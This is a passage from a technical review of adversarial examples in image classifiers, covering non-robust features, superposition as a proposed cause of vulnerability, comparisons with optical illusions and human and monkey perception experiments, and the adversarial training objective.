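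The hidden patterns don't always help, even on ordinary pictures. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained, or robust, one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures. The standard network correctly classified 5,002 pictures that the robust one got wrong, and the robust network correctly classified 2,140 that the standard one got wrong. When the researchers removed fine detail from those 2,140, the standard network got up to 31.8% right. They take this as evidence that fragile patterns had misled it. But some of these pictures may have been borderline cases, because trimming 2% off the edges took about a third of the pictures out of the group and brought in about as many new ones.

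In medicine, these patterns can raise accuracy under familiar conditions and lower it under new ones. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images, and their models scored well above chance on all of them. On tissue slides, accuracy was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. The researchers used random targets, so visible features may have contributed a little to the accuracy.

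An ordinary network classified 88.55% of unaltered slides correctly, and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. When the researchers blurred the slides, added noise or made other changes that weren't designed to fool either network, accuracy fell to 24.89% for the ordinary network and 45.78% for the adversarially trained one. A laboratory whose slides always come from the same scanner might still prefer the ordinary network, while a laboratory that receives slides of varying quality would have reason to choose the adversarially trained network.

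## Storing more features than there are dimensions

The relabelling experiment showed that adversarial changes often contain patterns that help to classify ordinary pictures. Gorton and Lewis look for the cause of adversarial examples in how the network stores features. On their account, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attacker can activate one by slightly changing many others. This testable account is the most specific current version of the claim that efficient compression makes networks vulnerable.

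### Five features in a plane

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, one per neuron. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in this space. The farther the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

A space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, so if a layer stores more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the layer's activation vector extends along that feature's direction. Other active features with overlapping directions distort the reading, an effect called interference.

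Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. Such a network receives n feature values x, squeezes them into m numbers h, and tries to recover the originals:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions w₁, …, wₙ. The bias b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

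Networks that compressed five features into two dimensions stored them differently depending on how often the features were active. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions, so they didn't interfere, and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon, which caused interference between them.

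Suppose the five directions have length 1. Neighbours are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, while non-neighbours overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, each of its neighbours gets a false reading of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 cancels this, and ReLU removes the negative readings. Feature 1 then comes out as 0.69 instead of 1, and the other four features come out as 0.

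Now suppose features 1 and 3 are both active, and feature 2, which lies between them, is not. Feature 2 gets 0.31 from each neighbour, so even after the bias it has a false activation of

0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31.

The two active features nearly cancel each other. Each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which ReLU turns into zero, so the network detects only the feature that is absent. A bias of −0.62 would prevent the false activation but also cut the reading of a single active feature from 1 to 0.38.

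If each feature is active in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, both neighbours of feature 2 are active together in only 1% of inputs. Because training reduces the average error, it can leave an error this rare in place, but an attacker can activate both neighbours every time.

### What an attacker gains from overlap

When a layer stores many features, an attacker doesn't have to activate any of them fully. Changing the feature values by δ₁, …, δₙ shifts the reading of feature j by

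δ₁(w₁ · wⱼ) + … + δₙ(wₙ · wⱼ).

If the whole change has an L2 length of ε, the largest possible shift is

ε · √[(w₁ · wⱼ)² + … + (wₙ · wⱼ)²].

With perpendicular directions of length 1, this is ε. With n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, its root-mean-square over all the features is at least ε√(n/m), however the directions are arranged. For the pentagon it is √2.5 ≈ 1.6 times ε, and for 100 features in 20 dimensions it is at least √5 ≈ 2.2 times ε. Many tiny overlaps therefore help an attacker as much as a few large ones. The formula leaves out the bias and ReLU, which block shifts too small to cross the threshold.

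Elhage and colleagues attacked their small networks with changes a tenth as long as the average input. As they made the features sparser (less often active), the networks packed more features into each dimension, and their vulnerability rose more than threefold. This vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

"Toy Models of Superposition" leaves open how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are good explanations that don't involve it. If superposition were a major cause, the paper predicts, robust networks would be less accurate, because they would have to store fewer features, and they would be easier to interpret. Adversarial examples would also transfer between networks that arrange their features alike. In a brief experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took perturbations with a norm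 80% that of the input.

### Gorton and Lewis's experiments

Gorton and Lewis used the same kind of network, with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 copies on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. To measure vulnerability, they looked for a change to the input, a tenth as long as the average input, that greatly increased the reconstruction error. They compared the result with that of a network without superposition.

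Sparser features led to more superposition and more vulnerability. With the attack Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. With a more standard gradient attack, the trend was similar, except that vulnerability dipped when the network arranged its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip.

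Changing how often features are active also changes the data, which could affect vulnerability in other ways. A network with more features to store might be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to exploit. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser data should, if anything, make a network look more robust, because fewer of its outputs are active and able to respond to an attack.

A further experiment avoids part of this problem by training new networks on the same data, with half of the training adversarial. These networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. In one detailed comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The robust networks were often even more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so the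 arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

This is good evidence that superposition and vulnerability affect each other in this model. But the model reconstructs a list of features and doesn't classify anything, and the attacker can change each feature directly. An attacker who alters a photograph can only change pixels, and may need a large change to activate a particular feature.

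Gorton and Lewis looked for evidence in real networks, using versions of ResNet18, a common image network, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders. Each one learns a large set of directions and rebuilds a layer's activity, as closely as it can, from only a few of them at a time. They reasoned that more superposition should make this harder, because there are more features to find and more of them are active at once. With 8, 16 or 32 directions allowed at a time, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately.

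They couldn't think of another explanation for this result, but adversarial training may make a network ignore fine detail, which could make its activity simpler and easier to rebuild whether or not its features overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that nobody has tested this result for confounding factors.

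Gorton and Lewis also counted the active autoencoder features. In the last stage of the network, ordinary pictures activated 126 on average, and pictures altered by a strong attack activated 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work by nudging many features at once. But pictures altered by a weaker, single-step attack activated only 128, and unusual inputs may activate more features for other reasons.

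Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed, so they can't say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes or rule out other causes. They still suspect that superposition may be the main cause.

### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on classifiers. In its artificial task, each input lists the amount of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The researchers could therefore compute the correct label after any change to the input, and they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct label. The network uses weighted sums to compress the input into m dimensions and then to compute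 k scores from them.

For such a network, the best way to raise the score of a target class t relative to the original class s is a change

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ),

where Wₑ holds the weights that squeeze the input and wₜ and wₛ are the directions along which the network reads the two scores. In the trained networks, the direction that stored the evidence for a class roughly matched the direction that read its score. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for every class c in proportion to w_c · (wₜ − wₛ), including classes that have nothing to do with the attack.

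Suppose a network represents three classes in two dimensions, and the directions for the first two are w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). An attack that turns class 1 into class 2 moves the representation along w₂ − w₁ = (−1, 1). If the direction for class 3 is (1, 1)/√2, its dot product with the attack is 0, so the evidence for class 3 doesn't change. If the direction is (1, −1)/√2, the dot product is −√2, so the evidence falls sharply. Both networks represent three classes in two dimensions, but the best attack is different for each.

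Real attacks closely matched this formula. The cosine similarity between the changes found by a standard gradient attack and the predicted ones was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30, compared with about 0 for random changes. This match is unsurprising, because a gradient attack on a network made of weighted sums should find roughly this direction anyway. In an independent replication, attacks matched the formula even in networks with perpendicular directions, where they failed to change the answer, so the match shows what attacks do to the network but doesn't explain why they succeed.

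Experiments that vary the amount of superposition are more informative. A network with as many dimensions as classes learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks on it succeeded. The table shows how robust accuracy fell as Stevinson and colleagues added classes, and what the replication found.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions: Stevinson and colleagues | 2 dimensions: replication | 5 dimensions: Stevinson and colleagues | 5 dimensions: replication |
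|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The replication found the same trend, although some figures differ by almost 20 percentage points. Its networks trained for four times as many steps, and its attacks were stronger. Adding classes also makes a task harder, but that can't explain the whole decline, because robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

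The same task may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, their overlaps are the same, and so is the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on three versions of the data. When evidence for the classes occurred independently, the networks arranged seven classes in a plane in different ways, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

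Stevinson and colleagues suggest that a network keeps features apart if they often occur together, so that they interfere less. The replication found this only when the network had enough dimensions. In very narrow networks, pairs of features that often occurred together moved onto a shared direction instead.

### The same test on photographs

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a layer with 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the ten class scores. They then used the overlaps between the class directions to predict how an attack changes the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2/255.

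| Dimensions before the scores | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The predictions worked well when the layer was narrow. For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". Stevinson and colleagues found a similar pattern without inserting a layer. They increased weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, which made the network use fewer of its 384 dimensions.

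The last column is harder to reconcile with the idea that superposition is the main cause. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap by a factor of five, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points. The attack made about 80% of the initially correct answers wrong in the narrowest network and about 85% in the widest.

Robust accuracy stayed flat, while accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures rose from 50.2% to 77.2%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability is not just due to a lack of capacity. That inference is reasonable, but the result also shows that overlap in the last layer was not why these networks stayed vulnerable. Features could still overlap in earlier layers, where the researchers did not control the overlap.

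They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can also be vulnerable without it. An attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. They suggest that weakness may be superposition in networks that are short of capacity and something else in others.

### More features and more robustness

If superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that whether it does depends on the network and the task.

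They also used sparse autoencoders, but they measured how evenly a layer's activity was spread over the autoencoder's features. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

F, the effective number of features, is 4 when four features are equally active. If one accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons. In toy networks with known features, this measure correlated with the true amount of superposition at 0.94.

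Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of many sizes against attacks of increasring strength. The number of effective features as much as doubled on tasks with two classes but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while networks with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the gain in the late layers disappeared.

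They call the two cases abundance, where a network has room to add features that help it resist attacks, and scarcity, where it lacks room and has to drop features. This contradicts the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. It is also hard to reconcile with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 results, in which the more robust networks appeared to have less superposition, although the two teams used different images and measures.

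A higher number of effective features does not necessarily mean more harmful overlap, however. A wide layer can double its number of features and still have a separate direction for each. Even in a crowded layer, the features could be rearranged so that their overlaps matter less, and the measure counts features without taking into account the angles between them. The measure also depends on how well the autoencoder works. Bereska and colleagues advise using it only to compare networks, and they report patterns they can't explain, such as feature counts that rose under mild adversarial training and fell under stronger training. They leave open the causal connection between superposition and robustness.

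### Narrow networks and wide ones

Critics of the superposition account also point to the shape of networks. If narrow layers are more crowded, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones with the same accuracy and number of weights. But in one comparison, the deep and narrow networks were more robust.

Defenders replied that the account doesn't predict this, because two networks that learn the same features and have the same number of neurons should have about the same amount of superposition. The critics answered that each layer has to pass on whatever information about a picture the later layers need, so a narrow layer must pack more into each neuron.

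The comparison is difficult because networks with similar numbers of weights can have different numbers of neurons. The number of weights between two layers is the product of their widths, so sixteen layers of 100 neurons have about as many weights as four layers of 200, around 160,000. But the narrow network has 1,600 neurons and the wide one has 800. The narrow network has more room if it can spread its features over different layers, and less if every layer needs all of them. Settling the dispute would require measuring both how many features each layer stores and how robust the network is.

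The usual way of counting features in toy models won't work here. Elhage and colleagues add up the squares of the weights and divide by the number of dimensions, which gives the number of features per dimension if each stored direction has a length of about 1. Their networks use the same weights to store features and to read them, so the length of the directions matters. But in many ordinary classifiers, multiplying a layer's weights by ten would raise the count a hundredfold without changing any of the network's decisions.

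### Whether superposition makes vulnerability unavoidable

Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, a network can't become robust without giving up the extra features that superposition lets it store. Part of this trade-off is mathematically certain for a layer that stores and reads features along the same directions, because with more features than dimensions, interference can't fall below the √(n/m) limit.

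But this limit can be quite low. A layer with 512 dimensions that stored 1,000 features would amplify an attacker's changes by a factor of only about 1.4 on average. Real layers may store many more features than that, and Gorton and Lewis point out that errors can build up from one layer to the next. Even so, superposition amplifies changes that an attacker can already make to the features, and those changes would be small if earlier layers responded only weakly to small changes in the pixels.

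A network can also have wider layers, drop less useful features, or arrange its features in a way that is harder to exploit. Ordinary training favors storing extra features in superposition instead, because rare combinations of features add little to the average error. Adversarial training penalizes superposition more heavily. Bereska and colleagues' experiments with wide networks suggest that a network can become more robust without storing fewer features.

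There is strong evidence from toy models that superposition can cause vulnerability. The evidence from real image networks is mostly correlations and indirect measures, and the most direct test, widening the last layer, hardly improved robustness. Shi and colleagues also consider it an open question whether the mechanism is common in deep networks, or necessary for their vulnerability. Bereska and colleagues propose redesigning networks to limit superposition and then measuring the change in robustness. Making networks larger may not be a good substitute, because larger networks also tend to learn more features, as Stevinson and colleagues point out.

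## Whether optical illusions are the human counterpart

People who think adversarial examples are to be expected often point to optical illusions. In 2014 Goodfellow objected that pictures made to fool machines plainly did not fool people. Researchers have since tested this on people and monkeys, and found that human vision is not immune to such pictures but is much harder to fool than an ordinary network.

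### An illusion and an adversarial example side by side

An optical illusion is a picture or scene that most people with normal sight perceive wrongly, in a way they could check by measuring. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, which Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889, two equal lines have short fins at their ends. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the one whose fins fold back over it like arrowheads.

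In a standard adversarial example, a network classified a panda as a gibbon after the image's pixel values were changed by less than one brightness step in 255. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) that an ordinary image file could not store a difference that small.

| | Müller-Lyer illusion | Altered panda |
|---|---|---|
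| Size of the change | Plainly visible fins, an L2 change of about 22 in a small drawing | Invisible, an L2 change of at most about 1.5 |
| Whether the error can be aimed | Only at "longer" or "shorter" | This method only pushes a picture away from its correct label, but related ones can aim at a chosen label |
| How people find it | By noticing an effect and experimenting with drawings | With one gradient calculation, which works on many pictures |
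| Whether it transfers between observers | Yes, to nearly everyone, though its strength varies | To some other networks |
| Whether the observer can notice and correct it | A viewer can measure the lines, but they still look unequal | The network has no second way to check and reports 99% confidence |

The L2 figures assume pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with fins that cover 160 pixels in all.

The two errors also differ in kind, since the illusion makes people misjudge a length, while the altered panda image makes the network misidentify an object. People can see different objects in an ambiguous drawing, such as the famous one that shows either a young woman or an old one. Both readings are correct, so a viewer who sees only one hasn't made an error.

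Some adversarial changes are easier to see than the panda's. In a user study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people looking for altered pictures flagged 27.4% of them when each pixel value could change by up to 8 brightness steps, and 42% when it could change by up to 16. In a comparison of four attacks with the same 16-step limit, people picked out 84% of the pictures from the most conspicuous attack and about 30% from the least conspicuous ones.

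If an adversarial example is defined as an error that a person would not make, there could be none for people. Elsayed and colleagues therefore count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered picture. This works as long as the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, which becomes doubtful when larger changes are allowed.

### Arguments for and against the comparison

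The main argument for the comparison is that both kinds of error occur when an input breaks assumptions that hold in ordinary surroundings. The psychologist Richard Gregory explained the Müller-Lyer illusion this way. Outward fins resemble the far corner of a room, and inward fins resemble the near edge of a building. If two lines look equally long and one is farther away, the farther one must be longer. A visual system that corrects for distance is therefore right about rooms and buildings but wrong about lines on a flat page. Psychologists still dispute this explanation.

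Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that other researchers have reached a similar conclusion mathematically. These researchers argue that any classifier of high-dimensional inputs, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes some errors on noisy pictures. Suppose someone always gave the same answer to the same picture, and got 1% of pictures wrong under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. By the isoperimetric inequality, half of those noisy pictures would lie within an L2 distance of about 0.7 of one that the person gets wrong.

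But people's answers to the same picture vary, and some of their errors come from lapses of attention rather than any particular pattern of noise. The calculation also concerns very noisy pictures, not clear photographs. And as Veerabadran and colleagues point out, even if people must have adversarial examples, those examples need not be the ones that fool networks.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, rejects the comparison for four reasons. Human vision is much more robust, especially at recognising objects. Illusions take skill and effort to create, while a single step along the gradient can fool a network on many pictures. Human vision evolved to be very reliable on most scenes, with errors on a tiny share of possible scenes as the trade-off, whereas adversarial examples are common and can cause serious mistakes. Illusions also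 exploit many different brain functions, such as motion processing, attention and grouping, while most artificial vision systems do only one task.

Illusions might be easier to create if researchers could compute a brain's gradient as they can a network's, so the effort illusions take is weaker evidence of human robustness than it seems. Borji also allows that more complicated models may turn out to have more adversarial examples, in which case the brain's complexity would not protect it. During evolution, human vision only had to handle scenes that occur in nature, so our ancestors' survival is little evidence that we can resist pictures a computer has optimised to mislead us. Experiments are needed to settle whether people are more robust.

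### Pictures flashed for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues couldn't attack a brain directly, so they relied on transfer from image networks to people. They gave ten networks an extra layer that imitates the eye by blurring the outer parts of the picture, then altered each picture until it fooled all ten. The changes could be as large as 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which people can see.

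Thirty-eight people sorted pictures into two classes, such as cats and dogs. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that cut short further processing. People made more mistakes on altered pictures than on unaltered ones.

Any visible pattern might make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also added each perturbation upside down. On two networks outside the original ten, the upright patterns succeeded 57% to 89% of the time and the flipped ones at most 1.5%. The upright patterns also affected people more than the flipped ones did, but the difference was smaller. Veerabadran and colleagues, who apparently analysed the same data, put the difference in people's error rates at 4 to 9 percentage points.

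In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". In all three groups of pictures, they chose the answer the picture had been altered towards more often than chance. A loss of picture quality can't explain this, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

When people looked longer, the true class was obvious in most cases. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, and the error rate was 13.5% with the upright patterns and 8.9% with a control. They acknowledge that patterns this strong may simply have hidden important parts of the animals. Borji also objects that the changes were visible, the effects were small, and the experiment did not rule out other kinds of distortion, such as blur.

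### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested changes of 2 to 16 brightness steps, the range researchers commonly use against networks. People saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Each of the three main experiments had almost 400 participants.

In one experiment, participants might see two versions of a cat picture, one altered to look more like a cat to networks and the other less. They could have passed by choosing the sharper picture. Another experiment avoided this by altering each version towards a different wrong class, so participants might have to decide which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. People's answers to the same pair changed with the class they were asked about, so they weren't just choosing the sharper picture.

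Across the three experiments, people chose the version that networks would favour about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of 2 steps, people chose it 52% of the time in the experiment with two wrong classes, while a network that the researchers had not used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. If we assume that an observer follows the perturbation on some trials and guesses on the rest, people followed it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

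People in these experiments showed a slight preference, which is a much weaker effect than mistaking one object for another. When people classified single altered pictures, they made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 steps.

The effect suggests that people respond weakly to some of the patterns that networks rely on. Convolutional networks, whose design resembles parts of the visual system, and transformers, whose design does not, both produced changes that biased people's choices. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that the cause is probably a sensitivity, shared by people and networks, to subtle statistical patterns in natural pictures. In a direct comparison, people found the transformers' changes more convincing. Those changes contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the picture whose changes had stronger edges.

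### Larger changes designed by robust networks

Changes designed with adversarially trained networks affect people much more strongly. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo showed 119 people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose one of nine categories, such as dog, crab or insect. An L2 change of 30 disrupted about 90% of their answers. That is about 20 brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly. By the same measure, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

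The researchers could also choose the wrong category in advance. With the same limit on the size of the change, people named that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so short viewing times do not explain the results. People still needed changes about twice as large as a robust network did to be disrupted to the same degree.

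This is good evidence that moderate changes can redirect human judgement, but an L2 change of 30 is about 20 times as large as the panda's. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) notes that when the L2 limit is above about 20, anyone can fool people by pasting in another object, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the pineapple. For comparison with their own method, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo blended in a photograph of the target category, which had little effect, but pasting is more effective for the same L2 change. Some of the pictures altered by their method may actually show the target animal, in which case people who named it were not wrong. When the L2 change was limited to 9, people chose the target about 10% of the time.

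People also sometimes misclassify pictures altered within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked a network with 73.71% robust accuracy and collected the 2,629 altered pictures it got wrong. Three members of the team classified these pictures and then the originals. Their accuracy on the altered pictures was about 64%, on average 25% lower than on the originals.

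The researchers judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because too few participants recognised the labelled class. For 39% of those, the network and most of the participants gave the same wrong label. These attacks had apparently made the picture look like something else to people.

There are several reasons to treat this result with some caution. Only three people took part, all from the research team, and they may have done better on the originals because they had already seen the altered versions. CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that slight changes can matter more than in a full-sized photograph. The pictures tested were also the hardest quarter of the test set for an unusually robust network. If people classified the remaining 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, whereas attacks held to the same limit on changes reduce an ordinary network's accuracy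 to zero.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect in a lecture audience. Like the attacked model, most people classified an altered picture of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain. The changes were within 8/255, but the audience chose from a short list of classes, and two pictures are too few to show how often such changes work.

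### Single neurons in monkeys

Guo and colleagues looked for fragility inside the visual system. They recorded from 21 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps recognise objects. Each site picks up the activity of several neurons. The researchers built a network that predicted the sites' responses, used it to design small changes to pictures, and showed the altered pictures to the monkeys. They repeated this over six days, refining the network with each day's recordings.

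The sites responded even to an L2 change of 1, which is less than turning a single pixel from black to white. In a separate test, people shown two pictures in quick succession could tell whether one had such a change only 51% of the time, which is about chance. An average change of 4.0 made sites respond as strongly to pictures from a category they normally respond to weakly as to pictures from their preferred category. The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than those in adversarially trained networks.

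Nobody tested what the monkeys saw, so this doesn't show that they misperceived anything. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, argue that fragile neurons do not imply fragile perception. If many neurons together represent an object, the overall pattern may stay stable even though an experimenter can disturb any one of them. Guo and colleagues had already raised a similar possibility, along with the alternative that primate object recognition is less robust than commonly assumed.

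In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) later steered several sites together, recording from groups of typically ten sites in three monkeys. Using nearly imperceptible changes, they could raise the activity of one chosen site beyond its normal range while the others stayed close to their usual responses. They could also produce chosen combinations of activity across a group, though the effects were weaker than their model predicted. The earlier result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of isolated neurons, but ten sites are a tiny part of the visual system, and this study also measured neurons rather than judgements.

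### Whether attacks target what people look at

If networks used the same features as people, an attack that fooled a network would have to damage those features, and people would be more likely to notice the change or make the same mistake. Linsley, Feng and colleagues tested this on 283 networks in *Adversarial Alignment* (2023). They attacked 1,000 photographs and compared where the changes fell with maps of the parts that people consider important for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels.

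More accurate networks needed larger changes before they failed (a rank correlation of 0.70), but the attacks on them matched the human maps less well (−0.53). The average correlation between attack and map was 0.38 for a network with 79% accuracy and −0.15 for one with almost 90%, so attacks on the more accurate network tended to change parts that people find less important. Linsley and colleagues improved both robustness and the match by training networks to use the parts marked on the human maps. But their attack had only three steps, which may overstate how large a change the networks can tolerate, and they didn't test whether the altered pictures fooled people.

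Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how machines had labelled adversarial images. People often guessed correctly, including for some images that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attribute much of this to educated guessing. Participants could match a colour or another superficial feature to one of a few possible answers. When the researchers controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement between people and networks dropped to near chance.

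In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust networks agree with people on images other than natural photographs. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which a pair of robust networks labeled differently. For example, one network might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit.

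Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. The four networks had to average 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with any given answer. But a network that saw the pictures as people do would have scored about 86%, and none scored much higher than the others.

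The researchers also tested 17 robust networks that they had not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. So a network can resist small changes to photographs and still have class boundaries quite different from people's.

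### Why human robustness remains unmeasured

Most of these experiments forced people to choose from a short list, which makes weak effects measurable but can also make them look more important than they are. Someone who chooses "cat" over "truck" for a picture of an omelette does not believe it shows a cat. In everyday life, the same person could answer "an omelette", "I can't tell" or "this picture looks odd".

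Elsayed and colleagues used short exposures partly because a brief glimpse leaves little time for later stages of vision to send signals back to earlier ones, which makes the brain work more like an ordinary network. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (2026) used exposures as short as 8.3 milliseconds and allowed people only 800 milliseconds to answer. It traced the differences to an early stage, so rushing people may not be enough to make them see like a network. Outside the laboratory, people can also look again or move closer.

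Forced choices and short exposures may exaggerate human weakness, but researchers probably miss some of it because they cannot access the brain's gradients. They have to design each attack on another system and hope that it transfers to people. Nakkiran's attacks on one network hardly ever fooled another. If each person's vision had weaknesses that were similarly unshared, the experiments on people would almost certainly have missed them. Reznik and colleagues make a similar point about their own study, in which a network agreed with people much less on pictures aimed at that network than on pictures aimed at other networks.

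The monkey recordings show that better access can make an attack much stronger. The effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days, as Guo and colleagues refined their model of the sites. They suggest running a similar repeated attack on people's judgements. Until someone does, every figure for human vulnerability is only a lower bound on the effect of the worst possible change.

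### What a shared weakness would mean

The comparison with illusions supports the claim that people are not perfectly robust and that some changes mislead both people and networks, but it doesn't show that the two are about equally vulnerable. Nobody has found changes that fool people nearly as badly as they fool ordinary networks while being just as small. This is encouraging for efforts to fix networks, because it suggests that much greater robustness is possible.

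If people turned out to be just as vulnerable, that would be a reason for more concern. Organisations often rely on a human reviewer to catch a machine's mistakes, and a picture that misled both would pass the review. Veerabadran and colleagues also warn that a bias too weak to matter for one viewer could have a reliable effect across a large population. Their example is altering a politician's photograph to make the person seem more trustworthy, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

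## Whether training can remove the vulnerability

Human vision suggests that networks could become far more robust. Whether the vulnerability is a fatal flaw depends partly on how much of it developers can remove and what they must give up to do so. Their main method is still adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014.

### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make a network's average error on its training pictures as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the error on each picture with the largest error an attacker could cause:

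min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

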